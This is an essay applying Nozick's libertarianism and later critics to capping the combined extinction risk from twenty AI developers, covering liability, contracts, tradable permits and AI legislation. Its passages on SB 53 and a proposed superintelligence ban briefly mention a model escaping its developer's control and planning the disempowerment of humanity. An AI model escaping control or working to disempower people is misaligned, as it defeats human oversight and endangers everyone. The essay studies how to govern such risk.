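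Nozick's main argument against the principle itself is the example of a neighbourhood that finds a public address system. Its residents decide to broadcast music, news and funny stories, with each of the 365 adults running the system for one day of the year. For 138 days your neighbours take their turns, and you sometimes open your window to listen. Then your day arrives. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up your day, since you might have preferred all along to have neither the broadcasts nor the work. You could at least avoid the benefit of the broadcasts by closing your window. But he also asks whether, if your neighbours take turns sweeping the street, you must imagine dirt as you walk along it so as not to benefit from their work.

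An obvious repair is to require people to contribute only if they gain more than they give. Nozick thinks this is inadequate too. You might gain only slightly while your neighbours gain a great deal, and still have to do an equal share of the work. Or you might be refusing in order to win support for a different scheme, such as reading the Talmud over the loudspeakers instead of philosophy. He adds that nobody may throw a book into your house and then take money from you to pay for it, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on. The thrower has even less of a claim if throwing books into houses is his best form of exercise, since he then benefits too.

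These are good objections to a general duty to contribute in return for benefits, but unlike a resident who refuses to broadcast, a developer that ignores the cap endangers people. The Talmud example applies more directly to AI. A developer might agree that the total risk must fall but reject a lottery because it thinks permits should go to the companies with the best safety tests. Joining the lottery would make it harder to replace.

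Nozick allows that someone might find a version of the principle that avoids his objections. But he thinks this version would be so complicated that people in a state of nature could not also claim a right to enforce it, and that they would still need one another's consent. Rabinowitz points out that Nozick's own principle of compensation is at least as hard to apply. People must agree on which acts are too risky, who has been disadvantaged and how much compensation is due. Yet Nozick says people may enforce this principle.

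### Rabinowitz's narrower principle

Rabinowitz's lake case shows what follows if Nozick is right. Smoke from many factories blows across a lake to the opposite shore, and no single factory is bad enough to close. In his thesis, Rabinowitz adds that the people downwind can't even charge a factory for their fear, because no single factory causes it. They can make the owners pay for any damage the smoke does, but they can't force them to cut back, and the owners have little reason to agree to it while the wind carries the smoke away from them.

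Rabinowitz thinks that a narrower version of the principle of fairness can deal with dangers that build up from many sources. When a group of people voluntarily follow a public rule, they may enforce it against someone outside the group if all of these conditions hold:

- The rule is meant to apply to that person, and he knows what it requires.
- He benefits from the fact that others follow it.
- He is better off following the rule and receiving the benefit than he would be with neither.
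- The aim of the rule is to make each person more secure against others crossing her boundaries.

Nozick's broadcasts and books fail the last condition because they offer people something pleasant instead of protecting them from harm. Rabinowitz compares his principle to two cases Nozick doesn't discuss. In one, you find a person unconscious in the street and pay for an ambulance that saves his life. In the other, a storm breaks your neighbour's windows while he is away and unreachable, so you board them up to keep out the rain and looters. Rabinowitz thinks you could plausibly make either man repay you, though neither agreed to.

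In these cases, nobody could ask for consent. Rabinowitz gives two reasons for giving less weight to the lack of consent when many people create a danger together. First, asking everyone would be extremely expensive. Second, protecting some people sometimes means protecting the rest, so each person has a selfish reason to refuse even if he wants the protection. Nozick uses the same incentive to explain why voluntary agreements fail. Rabinowitz concludes from it that a refusal deserves less weight, because a person may refuse a scheme that he would accept if refusing meant going without its benefits.

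He also gives two reasons why holdouts act unfairly. First, they force cooperators to restrict themselves more to keep the danger below the limit. In the example of the 1% cap, one refusal would require the other nineteen to cut their risks from 0.050% to 0.027%. Second, holdouts gain an advantage over their competitors, since they can do risky things the others have given up. An AI company that skipped expensive precautions could release its products sooner and take customers from the companies whose restraint was protecting it.

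Rabinowitz's principle seems to make a stronger case for restraining AI developers than for restraining the factories by the lake, even though he introduced the problem with the factories and did not consider AI. Because the factory owners live upwind, they gain nothing from one another's restraint and could say that the second condition doesn't apply to them. AI developers would gain from one another's restraint, since an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too.

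But the principle protects the public only indirectly. Only the developers that hold back can complain of unfairness, because they pay more and lose customers. Most of the people in danger have no AI system to give up. If all twenty developers ignored the risk, none would be exploiting the restraint of others, so the principle would give nobody a claim against any of them. Rabinowitz assumed that everyone both creates risks and bears them, which is roughly true of driving but not of building powerful AI.

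### From a fair share to a fair procedure

The narrower principle also lets people write very unfair rules. Suppose developers A, B, C and D adopt a rule under which only A and B may release their systems, and A and B pay C and D to stop. The rule is meant to protect everyone, and the other sixteen developers may well prefer a 1% risk without their own releases to a 9.5% risk with them. The rule would then meet Rabinowitz's conditions, and the four could force the sixteen to obey it.

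Rabinowitz recognises that letting some people take over the right to make rules is arbitrary. He concludes that anyone who accepts an enforceable principle of fairness must also accept principles for choosing who may publish, interpret and enforce the rules, for sharing the costs, and for deciding when people must obey a rule they think mistaken. He calls this whole position the "natural position".

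As an example, he suggests judging rules about risk by whether they do three things:

- keep each person's risk of having her boundaries crossed below a specified level
- ensure that people who are harmed receive compensation
- compensate people whom a prohibition puts at a disadvantage

Among rules that do all three, people should choose the one that does the most good overall. They will disagree about which rule that is, and they tend to favour rules that suit themselves, so each person should have a vote. Those who lose the vote must sometimes obey a reasonable law that they do not consider the best.

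Rabinowitz prefers this to negotiation because people bargain from unequal positions. If people's existing rights leave them in an intolerable situation, they may accept almost any alternative, including one designed mainly to benefit someone else. The twenty developers could settle on a 1% cap that suited the richest of them, and the public would have no say in it.

His solution is individualist about what the rules protect, but not about who may use force or against whom. Each person's boundaries still matter separately, and no one has to make sacrifices for the good of "society" as a separate being. But officials chosen by a fair procedure would have rights that no private person has, which contradicts decomposability. They could also stop a developer because of what nineteen others were doing, which contradicts the independence principle. Rabinowitz argues that Nozick's basic ideas, such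 as the separateness of persons, don't require either commitment. Nozick's presumption in favour of liberty does support the independence principle, since that principle permits more acts. But each extra risky act it permits also makes other people less safe, and Rabinowitz thinks a good solution can't ignore that.

### What a follower of Nozick can answer

A follower of Nozick can point out that developers, unlike people who are unconscious or away on holiday, can be asked whether they accept a cap. If one of twenty companies says no, forcing it to comply is very different from boarding up the windows of someone who can't answer. Rabinowitz admits that his principle conflicts with the libertarian ban on aggression, since it sometimes allows force when people could easily have asked for consent. It wouldn't even let someone who disliked the scheme pay the cost of being left out. Nozick, by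 contrast, thought that people who set up a compulsory scheme must design it so that others can opt out, and must pay for doing so.

The follower can add that a selfish motive doesn't cancel a right. In an example from Rabinowitz's article, a girl is drowning and a fisherman named Sam demands $4,000 from her father for the use of a rope. Rabinowitz takes it as settled in libertarian thought that the father may not take the rope by force. If Sam can exploit a drowning child and keep his rights, it is hard to see why a company should lose its rights by holding out for a better deal.

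Rabinowitz could reply that Sam is only refusing to help, while the company is creating part of the danger. If the company had a right to impose a 0.5% risk on everyone, its motive for refusing would be irrelevant, but the argument over the cap is about whether it has that right. Rabinowitz answers another of Nozick's arguments in a similar way. Nozick held that once we know who owns what, fairness can't justify forcing people to contribute to ending poverty. Rabinowitz says this shows, at most, that fairness can't override rights to take risks once we have settled what those rights are. We may still need to consider fairness to settle them.

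Nozick's followers have a strong reason to keep the independence principle. Without it, a person can't find out what she may do by examining her own conduct alone. A company that obeys every rule could lose its right to continue because a competitor opened in another country. Someone who values rights because they let people plan their lives will find this unattractive.

But Nozick may not have held the principle consistently. He accepted a version of Locke's condition that people who take unowned resources must leave "enough and as good" for others. As Rabinowitz notes, many people acting independently can together violate this condition, and Nozick seems willing to let a central authority correct the violation. If so, he needs to explain why people may correct a shortage that builds up from many small acts but not a danger that builds up the same way.

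### Can natural rights support any state?

Nozick held that a state has only the rights that individuals already have, so even if he justified a minimal state, that state could not impose the cap on developers that refused it. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick did not justify even a minimal state.

Nozick justifies the state by describing how one could arise without violating anyone's rights. People in a state of nature hire protection agencies, and one agency becomes dominant in each area. It then forbids outsiders to use risky methods of justice on its clients, and compensates the outsiders by offering them protection. Warren accepts that agencies could form and one could become dominant without violating anyone's rights. He thinks the justification fails when the dominant agency uses force against outsiders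 who never agreed to its authority.

Warren distinguishes three views of rights. *Absolute* rights permit a boundary crossing only with clear-headed and informed consent. *Bounded absolute* rights may also permit one when consent is impossible, when a moral catastrophe is imminent, or when it is needed to avoid another crossing. *Restricted* rights have further exceptions, such as Nozick's permission to restrain risky people and compensate them. Warren argues that a state without everyone's consent violates both absolute and bounded absolute rights. Restricted rights might permit a state, but he sees no principled way to keep their exceptions from expanding to permit far more than a minimal state.

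Warren doesn't discuss AI, but one can apply these views to the cap. Absolute rights would forbid imposing it on a developer that refused. Bounded absolute rights look more promising because they allow an exception for imminent catastrophes. Warren's example is a Professor Evil whose machine will destroy reality at the press of a button. But it isn't obvious that a 9.5% chance of catastrophe counts as "imminent". If it does, the exception would permit force, but someone would still have to choose which eighteen developers to stop.

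Warren wants to justify force only as self-defence against aggressive acts, and he refuses to define aggression by a level of probability. An armed robber who tries to enter a house has begun to cross a boundary. Known robbers who meet for pizza may make a robbery more likely, but they haven't begun one. A developer that trains a dangerous system without meaning to hurt anyone seems closer to the robbers who meet for pizza. Warren could therefore resolve the tension in Nozick's argument by rejecting its third step. If none of the developers is an aggressor, nobody may prohibit what they do together.

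Warren's criticism of Nozick's compensation also applies to the cap. If the dominant agency offers outsiders cheap protection, people have a reason to remain outsiders, and existing clients may leave to get the lower price. Similarly, if people who wanted the cap paid developers to stop, a developer would do better to hold out for payment than to join voluntarily. New companies might even enter the industry to be paid to leave it. Nozick could avoid much of this, because he would not compensate a manufacturer for losing the use of an unusually dangerous process. But then he would be forcing the developer to stop without payment, which Warren would find even harder to accept.

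Warren's argument will persuade people who are more certain that rights are absolute than that anyone may limit the total risk. Others can reply that if absolute rights mean nobody may stop twenty companies from jointly creating a 9.5% chance of killing everyone, that may be a good reason to doubt that rights are absolute. Warren's worry that exceptions multiply is fair, but his bounded view already contains three exceptions, and he has doubts about some of them. He too has to explain why the list should end where it does.

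Nozick's views later moved in the direction Warren warns about. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate", partly because it neglected what people express by acting together through democratic institutions. He thought people might have to pay taxes for programmes they didn't support. In a 2001 interview, however, he said reports of his break with libertarianism were much exaggerated. According to Warren, he suggested that people with moral objections to a programme could direct their taxes elsewhere if they paid 5% more. That could work for public spending, because a programme can usually continue without the objectors' money. But a developer that paid to opt out of a cap would still expose everyone to its 0.5% risk.

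## Which limits on the total can be derived from individual rights?

To work, a limit on the total risk must bind developers that dislike it or give them a strong reason to accept it. Writers on rights and pollution have suggested several ways to get such a limit while giving the state no purpose except protecting individuals. They wrote about smoke, rivers and the climate, so applying their arguments to AI goes beyond what they wrote.

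### Making each developer pay for its share

Nozick thought ordinary lawsuits could control pollution when each victim loses a lot, but not when a polluter costs every American twenty cents. Nobody would sue over twenty cents, even though the total in 1974 would have been more than $40 million. He proposed letting any lawyer sue on behalf of the whole public. The lawyer would have to pay a share of the winnings to each person who asked for it, and would make a living from unclaimed shares and the earnings on shares claimed late. Other firms might charge a yearly fee to collect everything polluters owed their clients.

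The group suit creates no new rights. Each person already has a claim to her twenty cents, and the suit only makes it worth pursuing. Nobody has to set a limit on total pollution either, because a company will cut back once the payments exceed what it gains from polluting. Nozick wanted only to make it plausible that some such institution could work, and did not insist on the details.

A court would have to know each polluter's share, though. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), nobody could determine the shares. Vernon Barker had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after working with asbestos for himself and for two companies, one of which had since become insolvent. Doctors could not tell which period had caused the cancer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each employer owed only part of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament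 reversed this for mesothelioma less than three months later. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a victim can recover the whole sum from any one responsible employer, which may then claim the others' shares from them.

The difference matters when companies fail. Suppose twenty AI developers cause $200 billion of damage in equal shares, and eight of them go bankrupt. Under the Lords' rule, the victims collect $120 billion. Under Parliament's rule, they can collect the full $200 billion from the other twelve, if those companies have the money. The Lords' rule looks more individualist because no company pays for what another did, but it leaves the missing $80 billion to the victims, the only people involved who did nothing to cause the damage.

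Neither rule would help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay damages. Damages also deter less as disasters get bigger, because a company can't lose more than it owns. For example, if a company worth $1 trillion has a system with a 0.5% chance of killing ten million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss from lawsuits is at most $5 billion.

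So for the worst outcomes, developers would have to pay before anything happened. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, brought a claim of this kind against the German power company RWE. A lake above his town was growing as a glacier melted, and he wanted RWE to pay its share of the cost of preventing a flood. He first put RWE's share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions at 0.47%, which made his claim worth about €17,000. A later estimate lowered the share to 0.38%.

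The appeal court in Hamm dismissed the case in May 2025 because the danger to the claimant's own house was too slight. It found only about a 1% chance that a flood would reach the house within thirty years, and the water would then probably be too shallow to do serious damage. The court did not reject the claim because the emitter's share was too small. It accepted that German property law could in principle make a large emitter pay in proportion to its contribution, even for a danger on another continent. A court might well act on a smaller chance of death, but the ruling is still awkward for anyone who hopes to sue over a 0.5% risk.

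Lercher gives a reason to let people claim before they can prove harm. In 1978, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, found that they were living almost on top of a chemical company's buried waste. It remains unclear whether the waste made any of them ill, but most people think the company wronged them anyway. Lercher explains this by saying that people have a right not to have risks negligently imposed on them. English law is more restrictive. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann treated the creation of a risk as the damage, but only for people who had developed the cancer.

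If courts allowed such claims, group suits could make developers pay everyone they exposed to risk, an option Nozick thought too expensive to run. The table shows what one developer would owe, assuming again that courts value a life at $10 million.

| Risk of death the developer imposes on everyone | Payment to each person | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $400 trillion |
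| 0.05% | $5,000 | $40 trillion |
| One in 100,000 | $100 | $800 billion |
| One in a million | $10 | $80 billion |

The first sum is more than three times what the world economy produces in a year, so the rule would effectively ban developers whose risk is 0.5%. A very rich company might be able to pay the last sum. If twenty companies paid it, the total risk would be about one in 50,000. Liability could therefore keep the total risk low without anyone setting a limit on it, provided there were few developers and they paid in advance.

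The price is the weakest part of this. The $10 million reflects how people trade small risks against money, and using it would override the refusal of anyone who, like Sobel's Howard Hughes figure, would not sell at any price. The court would also have to decide what the probability is. A developer that estimated its risk at one in a million would offer $80 billion, while a critic who estimated it at 0.5% would demand 5,000 times as much.

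### A contract among the developers

A contract is easier to reconcile with Nozick's theory, since nobody is forced to sign. Shahar, in *Justice and Climate Change*, notes that a voluntary agreement on greenhouse gases is hard to negotiate and that everyone has an incentive to cheat. Negotiation is much easier for AI, since representatives of twenty companies could meet in one room.

Some leaders of AI companies say they would like a deal. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. It quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. They risk little by making these offers while nobody else has accepted, but a contract that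 takes effect only when everyone signs is designed for such conditional offers.

Cheating remains a problem. If a company expects to gain $100 billion from a forbidden release and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $200 billion to deter it. The company would also have to deposit the money beforehand, since a court destroyed in a catastrophe can't collect a penalty. And the developers would need inspectors who could detect a dangerous training run before it produced a dangerous system.

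If the developers solve all this and hold the total risk to 1%, the contract gives each of them a reason to respect the limit, but it doesn't give them permission to impose that risk on eight billion people who never signed. Two drivers who agree to race through a town at 60 miles per hour instead of 90 still don't have the pedestrians' consent. The signatories could also meet again next year and raise the limit to 5%. They might prevent that by promising the limit to the public too, since many legal systems let a contract give outsiders enforceable rights, but the developers would still have chosen the limit themselves.

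The public might instead try to buy the developers' restraint. Nozick distinguishes this from ordinary trade. Someone who buys bread is better off because the baker exists, but someone who pays another person not to harm her gets only what she would have had if that person had never existed. Nozick compares a person who sells such restraint to a blackmailer, who may charge only for what he gives up by staying silent. A developer that announced a dangerous project merely to sell its cancellation could therefore charge nothing. A developer that really intended to pursue the project could claim at most compensation for the disadvantages of giving it up, not a share of what its restraint is worth to everyone else.

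That would greatly reduce what the public has to pay developers for restraint, but it applies only when the risk is serious enough to justify prohibition. If nobody may forbid a developer from imposing its 0.5% risk, each developer can demand as much as the public is willing to pay.

### Permits that developers can trade

The Canadian economist J. H. Dales proposed another way of limiting pollution in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). A government would decide how much waste a lake may receive, sell rights to discharge that amount, and let the holders trade them.

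To keep the total risk from AI to 1%, an authority could issue a hundred permits, each allowing 0.01 percentage points of risk. A developer with a 0.5% risk would need fifty permits, so only two such developers could operate. If all twenty developers reduced their risks to about 0.05%, each would need five permits. One developer at 0.5% could also operate alongside ten at 0.05%.

This solves much of the selection problem. If each developer starts with five permits, one that finds safety expensive can buy forty-five from nine others, which then stop. No official has to rank the twenty systems. Developers that can reduce their risks cheaply also have a reason to do so, because they can sell the permits they no longer need.

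Nozick calls the proposal "elegant" but objects in a footnote that somebody has to decide centrally how much pollution is desirable. He had wondered whether independents might trade permits, but those independents would have created the permits by agreement. An authority that sets the total and imposes it on everyone needs a right to do so, and letting people trade permits does not give it that right. The market would work just as smoothly with a cap of 0.1% as with one of 20%.

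Deciding who should own the permits at the start is just as difficult. If people have rights against being endangered, a government that sells permits to endanger them is selling something that belongs to them. Giving each person an equal number of permits and making developers buy from the public would not solve the problem, because a risk of extinction cannot be divided among people. If a developer bought the permits of seven billion people and released its system, the billion who refused to sell would face the same danger as those who sold. So either each person who refuses can veto the release, or those who sell are also selling the safety of those who refused.

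Lercher thinks that whether trading is acceptable depends on the pollutant. American power stations trade permits for sulphur dioxide, and he finds it plausible that the public accepts this, since electricity is valuable and the pollution affects people fairly evenly. He rejects the same argument for mercury, which builds up in food, reaches a few people in large doses and can permanently damage the nervous system. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed mercury trading, eleven states sued to stop it.

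Lercher imagines two pollutants to show that adding up the risk is not enough. Pollutant A kills one in every million people exposed, at random. Pollutant B shortens everyone's life by a millionth, or about half an hour. The average loss is similar, but Lercher expects nearly everyone to think A much worse. So people who agree to trading in B have not thereby agreed to trading in A. On this reasoning, consent to the ordinary risks of new technology would not cover trading in the chance of a global catastrophe, which is much worse than either pollutant.

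A permit scheme also requires a quantity that regulators can measure. An inspector can measure the sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney, and the government can lower the cap the next year if too many people fall ill. But nobody can measure whether an AI system's risk is 0.05% or 0.5%, and no government could correct its mistake after extinction. And if the danger comes from the number of releases, as in the example where society can absorb only fourteen, permits based on each system's own risk would limit the wrong quantity.

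### A right not to face too much risk in total

A central authority would have a better claim to set the total if each person had the right, discussed earlier, to a limit on her total exposure. The argument would go as follows:

1. Each person has a right that others not expose her, between them, to more than a certain chance of death, say 1%.
2. Everyone who adds to that chance therefore has a duty to help keep it below 1%.
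3. Many ways of dividing the 1% among developers would respect the right, and morality does not pick out one of them.
4. Until someone fixes a division, no developer can know exactly what it owes, and the right remains unprotected.
5. Developers must therefore accept a reasonable public rule that fixes their shares, and the people exposed may have it enforced.

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about property in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He thought that claims to possessions remain provisional until a public authority settles them, and that people may compel one another to live under such an authority. Traffic is a more familiar example. People have a right not to be run over, but no natural right that others drive on the left. Once a country has chosen the left, driving on the right becomes a definite way of endangering people.

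Rabinowitz's version of the principle of fairness mainly protected people who were already holding back. Here, developers owe the duty to everyone they endanger, so they owe it even if all twenty ignore the risk, and they owe it even to victims who have no AI system to give up.

Shahar considers a right like the one in the first step because of a puzzle about how climate change affects storms. A changed climate would replace the whole set of hurricanes with a different and perhaps more destructive one, rather than just adding a few. Some people would lose their houses, while others would escape storms that would otherwise have struck them. If people have a right not to be put at greater risk, a householder does not have to show that her hurricane was one of the extra ones. The right also leaves people free to fly kites. A kite might disturb the air enough to cause a distant tornado, but it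 is just as likely to prevent one, so it does not increase anybody's risk.

Shahar doesn't claim to have proved that this right exists, and he leaves open whether someone who makes a tiny contribution is responsible for the result. He concludes that if climate change infringes rights, those who cause it must either offer morally significant reasons or cut back to a level they can justify. Someone could ask the same of AI developers, which are large enough to answer individually.

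A follower of Nozick would object to the fifth step on the grounds that individuals cannot give an authority the power to choose which developers continue if no individual has that power. A defender can reply that the authority takes nothing that definitely belonged to the developers, because no developer had a right to any particular part of the 1% until someone divided it. The follower of Nozick may repeat that a company's rights should not depend on what strangers do.

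Christmas (2023), in *Pollution and Natural Rights*, argues that whether something counts as rights-violating pollution depends partly on how social groups understand their own activities. He regards this as a serious difficulty for natural rights and offers no solution. If he is right, even the boundary between a single polluter and a single neighbour depends on something public, so it is harder to object to the defender's view on the ground that shares of a total risk do too.

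This argument is easier in one respect when the harm is a global catastrophe. Everyone would face nearly the same danger from AI, so a single rule could protect them all, whereas a rule about river pollution has to treat people upstream and downstream differently. But the rule would also have to reach every developer. Suppose twelve of the twenty developers are in a country that adopts the 1% limit and eight are elsewhere, each still at 0.5%. Those eight create a total risk of about 3.9%, so the country could close all twelve of its own developers and still not secure its citizens' right. Only an international authority, or governments acting under a treaty, could secure it.

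The right also protects fewer people than many who worry about extinction would like. Shahar discusses the *non-identity problem*, which arises because large changes in how people live affect who meets whom and which children are born. He concludes that a change in the climate doesn't infringe the rights of people born long after it if their lives are worth living, because they would not have existed without it. Extinction would prevent future people from existing at all, so nobody could say whose rights their absence infringed. A limit based on rights can count the eight billion people now alive, but it gives no extra weight to the generations that would have followed them.

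### The exception for catastrophe

Without these arguments, a government could still appeal to the exception for "catastrophic moral horror" that Nozick left open in a footnote. If twenty developers together have a 9.5% chance of killing everyone, the government may stop some of them even though none has violated a right. Shahar also thinks it reasonable that benefits to others might justify infringing a right in extreme enough situations, particularly when the infringement is minor. Forbidding a company to release a product is a minor infringement compared with punishing an innocent man to calm a mob.

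Whether accepting this exception means giving up the theory depends on how much a person expects from it. On the page after the footnote, Nozick imagines borrowing a tool on the condition that he not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds some fixed amount. He says the object is still a tool, even with respect to that restriction. By the same reasoning, people whose rights give way to a large enough gain are to that extent still available for others to use. So if Nozick accepted the exception, he could no longer say without qualification that individuals are inviolable.

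Someone who accepts the exception can still refuse to sacrifice one person to save two, or twenty. Philosophers call such a view *threshold deontology*, and many people who believe in rights probably hold some version of it. But it cannot provide a limit derived from individual rights, because the size of the total danger alone sets the limit.

The exception also doesn't lead naturally to a cap of 1%. A 9.5% chance of killing eight billion people means about 760 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 80 million. If expected deaths are the measure, the two developers that remained under the cap would still create a horror, and the exception would allow the government to stop them too. If only a certain or imminent disaster counts, the exception might not cover even the original twenty.

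Developers could also invoke this exception. A company that believed a hostile government was about to build a disastrous AI system might argue that the company may endanger everyone without asking, because this is the only way to prevent something worse. The government and the company would then disagree about a forecast. The exception gives neither of them the authority to settle that disagreement, so a public rule about who decides, and on what evidence, would have to come from another source.

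If a government did use the exception, it would still have to choose which developers to stop. If it chose by lottery, it would at least not be pretending that the losers had done something the winners had not, since it would be overriding the losers' rights and not enforcing anyone else's. Thomson's case of the locked medicine box suggests that the government would owe the losers compensation. Under Nozick's principle it might owe them little, since he thinks a manufacturer with other profitable things to do suffers no special disadvantage from losing the best of them.

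### What California's law could rest on

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

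The phrase "materially contribute" is useful in the case of the twenty developers because it can cover a model that would not have been enough to cause the disaster alone. The definition also excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a public source other than a large AI model. A developer therefore can't use that exclusion by pointing to what a rival's chatbot already reveals. But the definition requires a single incident, so it would not cover the gradual loss of trust and stability in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

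The law does not limit the total risk. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds they choose themselves, and to report serious safety incidents. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Twenty developers could obey it and still create a total risk of 9.5%.

A follower of Nozick could support the ban on misleading statements, since even a minimal state protects people against fraud. Compulsory publication is harder to justify that way, but liability and contracts both give it some support, because victims need evidence of what each company did, and developers that promise one another to be careful need a way to check that the others are keeping the promise. Publication is also a first step towards consent. Lercher imagines a neighbour who plans to spray pesticide and warns him a week in advance. The warning matters a great deal,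 but Lercher's agreement is what makes the spraying permissible. SB 53 requires companies to give something like the warning, but it doesn't require them to ask for anyone's agreement.

### What the proposed ban could rest on

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

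The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. A system counts as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

If a system of the second kind is likely enough to use its abilities, a prohibition can be justified without the arguments about totals, because each developer alone would exceed any plausible risk threshold. The first definition covers only ability, though, so a believer in individual rights would want evidence that a system that can do most of what people do is also likely to hurt them.

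The bill's ban on "precursor" traits is the hardest part to justify. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the text covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate research and break into computers, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have now.

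Reason also objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is too broad if it applies to every risk, because it would also protect a man who fires a revolver at a sleeping stranger and finds the chamber empty. The criminal penalties, which Cappelletti reports could reach twenty years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is not obviously unjust, since Lercher's right against risk also covers recklessness.

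But the man with the revolver endangers someone directly, whereas a person who funds a system with a precursor trait may be several steps away from any danger. The provision resembles the very wide net that Nozick described, which catches each act because it could belong to a dangerous collection. Liability, contracts and permits can't support it. The right against total exposure might support it if regulators could show that no narrower rule would keep the total down. Otherwise the provision's supporters would have to rely on the exception for catastrophe.

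The temporary pause is easier to defend. The bill would halt the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment, and that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Because the pause would stop every developer of advanced AI at once, nobody would have to choose among them. Nozick said that people may prohibit a dangerous collection of activities as a whole. The right against total exposure also fits a pause that lasts only until a public rule exists. Casar similarly complained that companies now decide how careful to be according to their own tolerance for risk.

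What happens after the pause matters more. If the department judged each system separately, the total risk could still grow too large. To respect a right against total exposure, the department would have to track the total and, once it reached the limit, refuse new systems or require earlier developers to reduce their risks to make room.

It would also need other countries to cooperate. The bill requires the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. Roll Call reports that in the week the bill was released, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.
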